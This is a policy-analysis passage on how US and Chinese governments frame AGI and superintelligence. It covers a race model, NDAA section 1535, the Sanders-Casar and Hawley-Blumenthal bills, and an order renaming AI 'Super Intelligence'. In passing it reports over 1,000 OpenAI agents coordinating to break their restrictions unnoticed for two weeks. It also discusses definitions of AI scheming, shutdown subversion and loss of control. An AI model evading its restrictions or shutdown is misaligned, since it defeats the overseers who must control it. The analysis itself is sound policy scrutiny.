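Four months later, Trump revived the comparison with the atomic bomb in his executive order of November 24, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*. The order describes a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It assigns the effort to the Department of Energy, whose laboratories descend from that project.

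The order resembles the Commission's proposal mostly in its language. It does not mention AGI. It directs the department to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train models for science on it, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them.

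Concerns about AGI include the automation of AI research as well as machines that can do everything. An AI that runs experiments on new materials is far from such a machine, and the order covers science in general rather than AI research in particular, though better chips would help AI too. The order treats faster research as an unqualified good, and the precautions it requires mainly protect the platform and its data from outsiders.

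### What 通用人工智能 means

Much of the evidence about China's intentions depends on how one translates 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), literally "general" or "general-purpose" "artificial intelligence". Chinese writers use the phrase for AGI, but they also commonly use it for what EU law calls "general-purpose AI", a category that includes ordinary chatbots.

The Commission's own staff has since pointed out the problem. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) distinguishes AGI as the Commission defined it in 2024 from "general AI", her translation of the Chinese term. She explains that Chinese documents use the term for broadly capable AI and do not equate such systems with human intelligence, though the two might be comparable in some or all fields. She also associates the term with practical aims such as raising factory output and fitting models to particular industries.

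In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, said that China should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, build an ecosystem for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. If the term is translated as "artificial general intelligence", China's leaders appear to have entered the race five months after ChatGPT came out, whereas "general-purpose AI" would mean they had noticed chatbots and wanted Chinese companies to make good ones. The second translation better fits the 21 measures that the city of Beijing published a month later to promote 通用人工智能, most of which dealt with computing power, training data, large models and uses in fields such as medicine and government services.

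The phrase does sometimes mean AGI. The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has it in its Chinese name, and its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, openly wants to build machines with humanlike general intelligence. Because the ambiguity can hide a real AGI program or suggest one that doesn't exist, a careful reader has to look at the instructions in a document.

### What Chinese plans ask for

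By that test, China's main plans are about using AI. The State Council issued the "AI+" initiative in August 2025, and Luong describes it as making widespread adoption the central principle of Chinese AI policy. The initiative aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In October 2025 the Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan urged the country to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications, which is also race language but applied to the use of AI in factories and services.

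Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's emphasis on applications both to limits on Chinese industry and to Beijing's policy. Luong considers it an open question whether China prefers this direction or has adapted to a shortage of chips. The answer matters a great deal for American policy. If the shortage explains the emphasis, export controls are holding China back, and its leaders might turn to AGI once they have enough chips. If they simply care more about factories, the United States has been racing toward AGI against a country with a different goal.

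DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step toward superintelligence. Luong found that the gap between leading American and Chinese models had "narrowed dramatically" in 2025. So there is strong evidence of competition between companies, including some Chinese ones that want AGI, and much weaker evidence of a national program to reach it first.

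### Talks between the racers

The two governments have discussed the dangers of AI throughout this period. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and on November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Three days later the Commission published its call for a race. Its report, current only to October, noted that Chinese officials had not publicly answered an American request for such a commitment.

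Talks resumed under Trump. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. They also set up a channel for incidents. In November Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front* compares the two governments' accounts. Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said that both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America pointed out that no written statement from the talks contained this.

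China's wording is closer to the concern about losing control than anything in the AI Action Plan, but it is vague and commits China to nothing verifiable. In 2024 the USCC complained that Beijing joined AI safety discussions while avoiding firm limits on military AI, and the Shenzhen statements don't address that complaint. They do show that neither government regards the subject as purely a contest.

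### How the race changes the concern

People who fear AGI generally describe a hazard that everyone shares. An AI that nobody can control threatens Americans and Chinese alike, whoever built it, so a delay in either country makes both safer. When AGI is framed as a race, the hazard is the other country's success. Delay is then dangerous because it gives the rival time to catch up, and a safety rule counts as a drawback unless it helps the country win.

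*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, makes the disagreement more exact with a simple model. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The model also includes enmity, *e*. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

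Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. To overtake a leader that chooses safety *s*, the other team must accept a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It survives its own victory with that probability. If it lets the leader win instead, it survives with probability *s* but values the result at only 1 − *e*. Overtaking is worthwhile when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* being greater than Δ/*e*. The safest level the leader can choose without losing the race is therefore:

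*s* = Δ / *e* (or 1, if the lead is larger than the enmity)

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The chance of disaster falls to 50 percent if enmity drops to 0.4, or to 60 percent if enmity stays at 1 but the lead doubles to 0.4. The numbers are only illustrations, but the formula includes the variable each side of the argument wants to change. Opponents of race language want to reduce enmity (*e*), and its more thoughtful users want to increase the lead (Δ).

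### The case for racing

Those users start from the belief that somebody will build AGI. Kuiken told Axios that "AGI seems to be the direction that everyone is headed," so it was critical for the United States to move first. If that is right, an American pause would only change who gets AGI, and the USCC expected whichever country led in key technologies to tip the balance of power in its favor. Americans who distrust their own companies may still prefer that those companies get AGI rather than the Chinese Communist Party.

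A lead might also improve safety. A country two years ahead, unlike one two weeks ahead, can spend six months on testing and still finish first. This is the best argument for the race frame because it addresses the original concern. Race language is also politically useful because it attracts more agreement than most ideas about AI. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that members of both parties agreed at a congressional hearing in June 2026 that the next AI breakthrough must happen in America.

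But a lead improves safety only if the leader gives up some of it to make time for testing, and neither the recommendation nor the Action Plan says when anyone would. The lead may also be hard to keep. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, faster American work also speeds up China's, and the two-year lead that was supposed to allow time for testing may never appear. The committees' answer was to punish the extraction and share information about it, which would help protect a lead if it worked.

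### The critics and their opponents

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the main academic case against the race frame in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They identified three dangers. Talk of a race can create suspicion and crowd out careful discussion of what AI should be for, even if nobody is racing. An actual race can lead developers to skimp on safety and raise the risk of conflict. Winning would concentrate great power in one group. They recommended describing AI as a shared project for the common good.

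Their first point has only partly held up. American and Chinese officials have kept talking through years of race language, much as the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms control while competing for advantage. But the suspicion is real. When the Commission's delegation visited China in July 2026, its first visit in seven years, it could not get many of the meetings it wanted, which makes it harder for Americans to ask whether China is racing. The analyst Denis Simon told 观察者网 that Beijing regards the Commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral investigator, so letting technology executives speak to it openly would carry risks for little gain.

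The point about winning deserves more attention in Washington than it has received. "Unchallenged" dominance is what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned against. The usual reply, that American dominance would be benign, requires other countries to trust the winner and assumes that the winner controls the AGI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that American leaders in government and industry now routinely spoke of a race with China to AGI or superintelligence, though there was little evidence that the Chinese state was racing. He feared that this talk would lead to a real race, because Chinese leaders who kept hearing that AGI would give America a decisive advantage would conclude that they needed it too.

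Defenders of the frame can answer that a lack of public evidence proves little, because governments hide programs of this kind, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. That argument has some force, but a secret program on this scale would need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which China has struggled to obtain. The possibility of a secret program also can't justify Helberg's statement, which presented the race as a known fact. The ambitions of DeepSeek and Alibaba are a better answer to Ó hÉigeartaigh, because a government that supports its leading AI companies may end up in a race to AGI without having decided to enter one.

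The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has argued since 2023 that companies invoke China to win public money and to resist regulation, because any rule can be presented as helping China. The Action Plan's section on red tape closely follows this pattern. So does the Commission's recommendation, which would mainly have benefited the AI, cloud and data center companies that received the contracts.

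A claim can help companies and still be true, and American officials have not always sided with companies because of the race. In June 2026 they made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, slowing one of America's strongest competitors over a specific security danger. Nobody has yet shown that they would do the same because a model was becoming too capable to control, which is where winning the race and addressing the original concern would conflict most.

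## Attempts to define AGI and superintelligence in law

Some members of Congress have tried to write AGI or superintelligence into law by name. The attempt that got furthest began on July 31, 2025, when Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604*, a bill that defined AGI and proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. Congress created the committee that December, but gave it another name and left AGI undefined.

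### From S. 2604 to section 1535

Rounds defined AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks. This is the ordinary meaning of the term except for the word "potential", which could extend it to systems that do not match people yet but might after more training.

The committee became law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Most successful federal AI legislation since ChatGPT's release has passed as part of this bill, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). Kraus also found that an earlier version of the 2026 bill contained Rounds's definition. The Senate passed its version on October 9. The two chambers did not set up a formal conference committee, so the leaders of their armed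 services committees negotiated the final text, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* explains. They released it on December 8 without the definition. The House approved the bill two days later by 312 votes to 112, and President Trump signed it on December 18 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The committee's duties changed a good deal between the two texts, but its members, deadlines and closing date barely changed. The enacted text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

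| Subject | S. 2604, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Field | AGI | "Advanced artificial intelligence capabilities" |
| Policy on future systems | No separate duty | A policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI |
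| Rival countries | Their progress toward the goal of AGI | Their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Military use | Applications and implications of AGI | Effects of "advanced or general purpose" AI on future commanders |
| Strategy | Adopting AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails and new ways to pay for it | "Risk-informed" adoption and oversight of advanced or general-purpose AI, with technical guardrails as well |
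| Human control | Not mentioned | Keeping human decision-making and the ability to override AI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
| Definition of AGI | Yes | None |

The committee on AGI became a committee on AI "futures", a word that could mean almost anything. The new name sounds like a euphemism, but the statute's list of duties still mentions AGI four times, so the subject is clear to anyone who reads that far. AGI was originally the committee's whole subject and is now the most advanced part of a broader one.

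The final law also deals more with losing control of AI than Rounds's bill, which named AGI in its title. The bill treated AGI mostly as something the Pentagon would buy and its rivals might use. It called for a strategy to adopt AGI and suggested financing it through purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees. The final law calls for a policy on "risk mitigation" and an assessment of "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". Someone who feared AGI for the usual reasons would probably prefer the final law, even though it uses the term less.

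One substitution did make the law harder to interpret. Rounds had written "artificial general intelligence", but the final text twice has "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from a legal research group, paraphrases the same duties as covering "advanced AI" and AGI. That may be what the drafters meant, but "general purpose" AI can also mean, as it does in EU law, the chatbots that soldiers already use.

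The committee can use the law's definition to determine what counts as AI, but not what makes AI general. Section 1535 defines "innovation ecosystem" and borrows its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the 2019 defense act, which lists five kinds of system or technique. One is any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". Dalton objects in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* that this could include basic statistical models, and that the definition has no meaningful thresholds. The definition was written for budgets and organization charts, before the current generation of language models.

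Journalists had to look elsewhere for a definition of AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's, under which AGI can match or exceed people "across any task". That is much stricter than the "most cognitive tasks" Rounds had proposed, so the article described an AGI that is further off than the one in his bill.

Kraus points out that the statute leaves AGI undefined but offers no reason for the change. Judging by the text, one reason may be that a committee that must plan for every system "more advanced than any existing" one doesn't need to know exactly where AGI begins. The negotiators may also have disliked the term or disagreed about what it meant, and the wording doesn't rule out either explanation.

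The lack of a definition does limited damage. Section 1535 imposes no duty on any company, so there is none to escape by arguing that a model isn't AGI. But Congress will find it harder to judge whether the committee has answered the question. If the committee's report describes AGI as a distant prospect, members won't be able to tell from the law which definition of AGI it should have used.

### The committee's first year

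The Pentagon had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material indicating whether it existed or had met. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because the law does not require it to announce either event. The committee's report is due on January 31, 2027, and the unclassified part must be public.

Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Its members include the deputy secretary of defense and the second-ranking officers of the armed services, who have little spare time. Basumallik and colleagues worry that members will hand the work to subordinates whose main aim is to produce a report that satisfies Congress. Depending on when it started, the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due. It then has nothing more to deliver in the 11 months before it closes at the end of 2027.

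The Pentagon's leaders also put speed ahead of alignment. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". That gives little reason to expect much from a committee on oversight.

At least one senator, Jim Banks, has pressed the Pentagon for details, asking Hegseth on March 3 for a briefing within 60 days. His letter, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), is mainly about China. But Banks also asked whether AI could become so good at AI research that progress suddenly accelerates, which he calls "rapid capability amplification" or "recursive improvement", and whether this could give one country a lasting lead. He also wanted to know how Chinese officials think about the risks of "so-called"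 AGI and superintelligence. The committee's statutory duties don't mention the pace of AI research, so Banks restored a part of the AGI concern that both Rounds and the negotiators had left out.

### Two bills on "superintelligence"

Two other proposals use the stronger word. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has, or "can easily be modified" to have, all of three characteristics:

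- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify or improve itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

A year later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to do so. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or is able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

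Superintelligence ordinarily means a system much better than people, but neither bill requires that. Hawley and Blumenthal's requires only that a system match people in most domains or tasks, which is almost exactly how Rounds defined AGI. Sanders and Casar's requires less than Rounds's definition did, since a "broad range" of tasks may be well short of most. A ban on superintelligence under Sanders and Casar's definition would therefore also ban AGI, and quite possibly some systems that fall short of it.

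This could be deliberate. People who think AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence have good reason to draw the line early, because a ban that waited until a machine had surpassed everyone would come too late. But the sponsors' announcement and summary describe the target differently. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", while the summary includes systems that only match it. The announcement also includes models that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban. In the summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of that ability, which implies that the developer could keep the model. Both documents describe forthcoming legislation, so the sponsors can still resolve these differences in the bill.

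The names have also become confusing since the White House order described in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Government departments now call the software they use "Super Intelligence", so an agency set up to destroy "artificial superintelligence" would have a target with nearly the same name.

### What the definitions measure

The most common test in these texts is whether AI equals people, but the texts set different standards for it. The U.S.-China Commission's 2024 definition required equality in "all" cognitive domains, Rounds and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in "most", and Sanders and Casar in a "broad range". Representative Pat Harrigan's proposed amendment to the next defense bill, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (June 2026), compares AI with human experts instead of people in general.

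| Text | Term | Level compared with people | Other tests | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds, S. 2604 | AGI | Potential to match them in most cognitive tasks | None | A Pentagon study |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Artificial superintelligence | Match them in most domains or tasks | Long autonomy and self-modification, both required | Advice to Congress |
| Sanders-Casar | Artificial superintelligence | Match them in a broad range of domains or tasks | Ability to disempower humanity, sufficient alone | A ban, with prison terms |
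| Harrigan amendment | AGI | Match experts in a wide variety of domains | The domains include weapons, hacking, autonomy and self-improvement | Pentagon planning |

The Hawley-Blumenthal and Harrigan texts include autonomy and self-improvement in their definitions. These criteria bring the definitions closer to what people fear, since a system that acts only when asked is less likely to escape human control, however well it answers questions.

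None of the four definitions uses economic output or profit, although some other definitions of AGI do. Auditors could check a profit figure more easily than anyone could check whether a system equals a human. But profit would be a poor trigger for a safety law, because millions of people would be using a system by the time it had earned enough to qualify, and a dangerous model that its developer never sold would not qualify.

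Hawley and Blumenthal also use computation, but for a separate purpose, to determine which developers their bill covers. Like the laws in California and New York, it applies to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, which it calls "advanced". Sanders had earlier used data centers as a proxy. A March 2026 draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) would have stopped the construction of new ones for AI. The draft quotes a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence, but it defines a building instead, including the server racks. Inspectors can find a building, but whether a moratorium on new data centers would prevent superintelligence depends on how much developers can do with the ones they already have.

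### Vague words and who interprets them

Every definition that compares AI with people raises two problems. The first is deciding which people to use. A typical adult, a trained professional and the world's best specialist perform very differently, and only Harrigan specifies which to use. The second is deciding how to count tasks. "Most cognitive tasks" implies a complete list of such tasks, and none exists. A tester who divides medicine into 50 tasks and carpentry into two will get a different result from one who does the opposite.

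Harrigan compares models with human experts across a list of domains. The comparison makes sense for hacking or chemistry, but he also lists "model autonomy", and it is unclear what a human expert's performance at that would be. He does not say whether a system must match experts in every listed domain or only in several.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is precise in form but extremely broad. It includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which would cover a customer-service chatbot that writes a poem for a customer. The bill's definition of "scheming behavior" is much better because it requires the system to deceive its designers or operators, such as by hiding its true capabilities or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism.

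Vague definitions matter more when the penalties are harsher. If the Pentagon's committee misjudges what AGI is, the result is a confused report, but under the Sanders-Casar proposal people could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a defendant would have a strong argument that "a broad range of domains" gives very little notice. The test about disempowering humanity is easier to understand, but it is harder to prove that a system meets it, because only an actual disaster would be conclusive evidence.

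Hawley and Blumenthal largely avoided this problem by separating the definition of superintelligence from companies' duties. A company could tell from its compute records whether it had to join the testing program, hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and keep its model off the market until it complied. The fine for refusing would be at least $1 million a day. The vaguer definition of superintelligence would guide only what the government studies. The program would advise Congress on whether AI might reach superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalization.

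This also determines who decides whether a system is superintelligent. Under their bill, the Energy Department gathers the evidence and Congress judges it. The energy secretary could propose replacing the 10^26 threshold, but the change would take effect only after a joint resolution became law. That protects companies from an overeager secretary but makes the threshold very slow to change. Sanders and Casar would instead give enforcement to a new cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers. That agency could act faster and would have far more discretion over what counted as superintelligence.

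### Acting before the harm

A law against superintelligence is of little use if the government can identify such a system only after it has done damage. Definitions based on what a system "exhibits" have this weakness because testers need a finished or nearly finished system to examine. Sanders and Casar seem to recognize the problem. Their summary tasks the agency with supervising "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", which assumes that someone might build it despite the ban. That job could be extremely hard if the fears about loss of control are right.

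The pause in their proposal would do more for prevention, because it would stop advanced AI development until the agency was running and had rules for reviewing models. The summary doesn't define "advanced", so the sponsors still need a way to determine, before training, which models the pause covers. A compute threshold is the obvious candidate.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers a company once it takes steps to start a large training run, which is earlier than the bill's definition of superintelligence suggests. But its prohibition applies only to deployment, which it defines as giving access to anyone outside the developer's custody. A company could keep using an untested model on its own computers while it paid the daily fine. This is a serious gap in protection against loss of control, because several of the 2026 incidents began in companies' own tests.

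Drafters use words such as "potential", "could plausibly" and "can easily be modified" to cover systems before anyone has proven them dangerous. The last phrase is the most useful, because a developer shouldn't be able to escape a rule by leaving out a tool that anyone could quickly add. But the Hawley-Blumenthal definition also requires the system's self-modification to pose "unprecedented risks to humanity", so an official would have to establish the danger before applying a term that is supposed to warn of it. Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 definition of frontier AI had the same weakness.

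### Three definitions applied to GPT-6.2 Astra

Axios noted that Sanders announced his ban on the day OpenAI released its Astra model. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the strongest public models at the end of 2026, and its results show how much the definitions differ in practice.

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Whether the model matched people on this test therefore depended on the software around it.

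Under Rounds's definition, GPT-6.2 Astra is probably AGI, because it isn't a narrow system and needs only the "potential" to match human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. A skeptic could reply that one reasoning test is weak evidence about most tasks, and the definition provides no way to settle the argument.

The model that OpenAI was selling at the end of 2026 meets the Sanders-Casar definition more clearly. A "broad range" is easier to reach than "most", and the clause on easy modification would let the agency rely on the 100 percent score from the adapted setup. The agency would not have to show that the model could overthrow anyone. On a literal reading, the model was already superintelligence, and the company would have to destroy it. The sponsors can hardly have intended this for every leading model, since a permanent ban on them all would leave little for a temporary pause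 on advanced AI to cover.

Astra does not meet the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, or at least has not been shown to. There is some evidence that OpenAI's systems can work autonomously for long periods. According to Sanders's office, more than 1,000 of the company's agents reached the internet in July, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break their restrictions, and OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. But this happened before Astra's release, and the agents got around limits in their environment. The bill requires that a system be able to modify or improve its own functions in ways that could escape control, and neither the July incident nor a reasoning score establishes that ability.

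OpenAI would still have to join the Hawley-Blumenthal testing program. Grok 3 had probably crossed the bill's compute threshold by early 2025, so a leading model released more than a year later almost certainly did too. Applying the compute threshold gives the clearest answer, but it is the least useful test of whether the model is close to AGI.

### Naming capabilities instead

The disagreement over GPT-6.2 Astra supports the advice that the Federation of American Scientists published in January 2026, after its roundtable in the Capitol. Speakers there had described AGI in three ways: as cognitive labor that scales with computing power, as a "deception machine" that could surround governments and armies with a permanent fog of war, and as a system that can "automate the process of automation" by speeding up AI research. The first is an economic effect, the second a strategic effect and the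 third a technical ability, and a system could fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

The paper does not choose between them. It suggests that agencies write thresholds for particular capabilities, such as automating a significant part of research and development, working autonomously over long periods, or contributing meaningfully to military decisions. Each threshold would have observable "signposts" to show that a system was approaching it. The paper presents this as an option for discussion, not necessarily endorsed by any participant. Its background chapter, by Oliver Stephenson, nevertheless defines AGI as systems that perform "the broad majority of economically valuable cognitive tasks" at a skilled human level or better.

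Naming capabilities is useful in practice because they will probably arrive unevenly, as several speakers expected. An official could respond to AI that automates research without waiting to see whether it also matches people at law or poetry. Experts who disagree about whether GPT-6.2 Astra is AGI might well agree on how many hours it can work unsupervised.

"Significant", "long" and "meaningfully" are also vague, but a rule could make them more precise by specifying a number of hours or a share of a laboratory's research tasks. Nobody knows how to put a number on equality with humans. A more lasting objection is that a list covers only the capabilities its drafters thought of, while a general system might do harm in a field nobody had considered. The secret hacking test in Order 14409 shows how narrow capability-based rules can become. The Federation's examples are better chosen because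 they include autonomy and the automation of research as well as military uses.

Harrigan's amendment would put a version of this advice into law. It would define AGI and have the Pentagon's chief AI officer maintain definitions for several "tiers" of it, based on abilities such as weapons design, hacking, strategic deception and producing more powerful AI. Tiers suit gradual progress better than a single threshold, and the Pentagon could revise them without asking Congress. But the definitions would be internal, so outsiders might never learn which tier a model was in.

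In the amendment, Harrigan also asks the Pentagon to assess the value of a secret, centralized project to build AGI. Participants at the Federation's roundtable had been skeptical of such a project because AI research is largely open, global and in private hands. Harrigan orders exercises on how AGI could cause a crisis, and training for generals on the difficulties of controlling it. For the same defense bill, Representative Valerie Foushee proposed a review of "catastrophic and other significant risks" from the Pentagon's use of AI. In her amendment, also titled *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, she calls the subject "advanced artificial intelligence".

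## The 2026 US order to call all AI "Super Intelligence"

While legislators argued over which systems to call superintelligence, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on September 29, 2026, applying the term to everything the US government had called AI. The order did the opposite of a euphemism by replacing a milder term with the strongest one in the field.

### From a complaint to an executive order

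In July 2025, at the launch of his AI Action Plan, Trump complained about the word "artificial" and proposed changing it because he thought the technology was "genius". He raised the idea again in a speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026. He argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

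The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, briefed the UN Security Council on the administration's approach. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence in the older sense of the word (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

Trump also polled his followers. According to Stanciuc, "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes on Truth Social against "superior intelligence," and the order cites no other consultation. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting, places the poll on X and lists "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence" among the alternatives. Trump may have run more than one poll.

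Trump signed the order a week after the UN speech, following a White House summit with technology executives. Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that the executives signed a separate accord. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes it as a voluntary safety agreement with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia. Robles reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

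### What the order does

The order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, press releases, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a log tracking the change, quotes a stricter clause, under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting". But the order sets no date for completing the change, so an agency with "AI" on its website has not yet broken any rule.

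The new name did not change existing law or companies' legal duties. The instruction applies only to the "maximum extent permitted by law", as the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), and existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until amended.

The order defines SI using the existing definition of AI in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which Congress adopted in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. That definition sets no minimum level of ability. It covers any "machine-based system" that works toward goals people have set for it and whose predictions, advice or choices affect a physical or virtual environment.

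The borrowed definition may be temporary. Kratsios had 60 days, until November 28, to submit proposed legislation. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the proposal had to address a federal definition of "super intelligence", possible changes to the references to AI in existing statutes, and any further action the executive branch should take. Wiley expected changes to the CHIPS and Science Act and to the laws that authorize federal AI research and standards. Kratsios would also have to choose between existing definitions, since the Pentagon's new steering committee uses a different one, taken from the 2019 defense act.

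No proposal seems to have become public by early December. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to send the text to the president, not publish it. Trump said on November 29 that the term would become mandatory in the United States, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026). But his order binds only the executive branch, and requiring private citizens to use the term would face First Amendment obstacles.

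### The administration's reasons

The administration argues that the name "artificial intelligence" no longer fits the technology. According to the order, as quoted in Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), current technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people began to speak of artificial intelligence. The order adds that they do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and "increasingly amplify human ingenuity" in science, medicine and nearly every other field. The White House's fact sheet, as Stanciuc summarizes it, says the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking. Trump has made the same argument, saying "It's not artificial, it's super."

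The order's account of the term's history is doubtful. In a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, John McCarthy and his co-authors used the phrase "artificial intelligence" and conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, which is at least as ambitious as anything in the order. "Artificial" also meant that people had made the intelligence, not that it was fake.

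The claim about current abilities is stronger, at least for the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra would arguably count as superintelligence under the definition Sanders and Casar proposed, so Trump is not alone in applying the word to existing systems. But the order's reasoning is about "today's frontier systems", while its definition covers every AI system, old or new.

The order also changes the meaning of "super". People who worry about superintelligence mean a machine so far ahead of humans that it might no longer need or obey them. The order uses "super intelligence" to mean a tool that makes Americans more capable, and drops the comparison with human minds that gave the word its original force.

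### A spam filter under the new definition

Under the order, even an ordinary spam filter is Super Intelligence, because it meets the statutory definition of AI. It is a machine-based system that people have given the objective of keeping unwanted mail out of an inbox. It predicts whether each message is spam and decides where to put it, which influences a virtual environment.

The same label would apply to a machine that surpassed every human scientist, so officials no longer have a clear official word for such a machine alone. The one-word spelling "superintelligence" might work in writing, but it sounds the same in a speech, and writers already mix the two forms. MIT Technology Review found a Federal Trade Commission press release that used "superintelligence" for what the president wanted agencies to call "Super Intelligence". The headline of Giella's article does the same.

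Officials can work around the problem in three ways. The order replaces "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" but does not mention "artificial general intelligence", so an agency could presumably still write "AGI", although many officials had avoided that term long before 2026. Officials can also add "frontier", as they did before the order, or describe the system. The October guidance from NIST and the security agencies, for example, defines an "SI control incident" by what the agents did and what limits they broke, and a definition that careful means almost the same with "SI" as with "AI".

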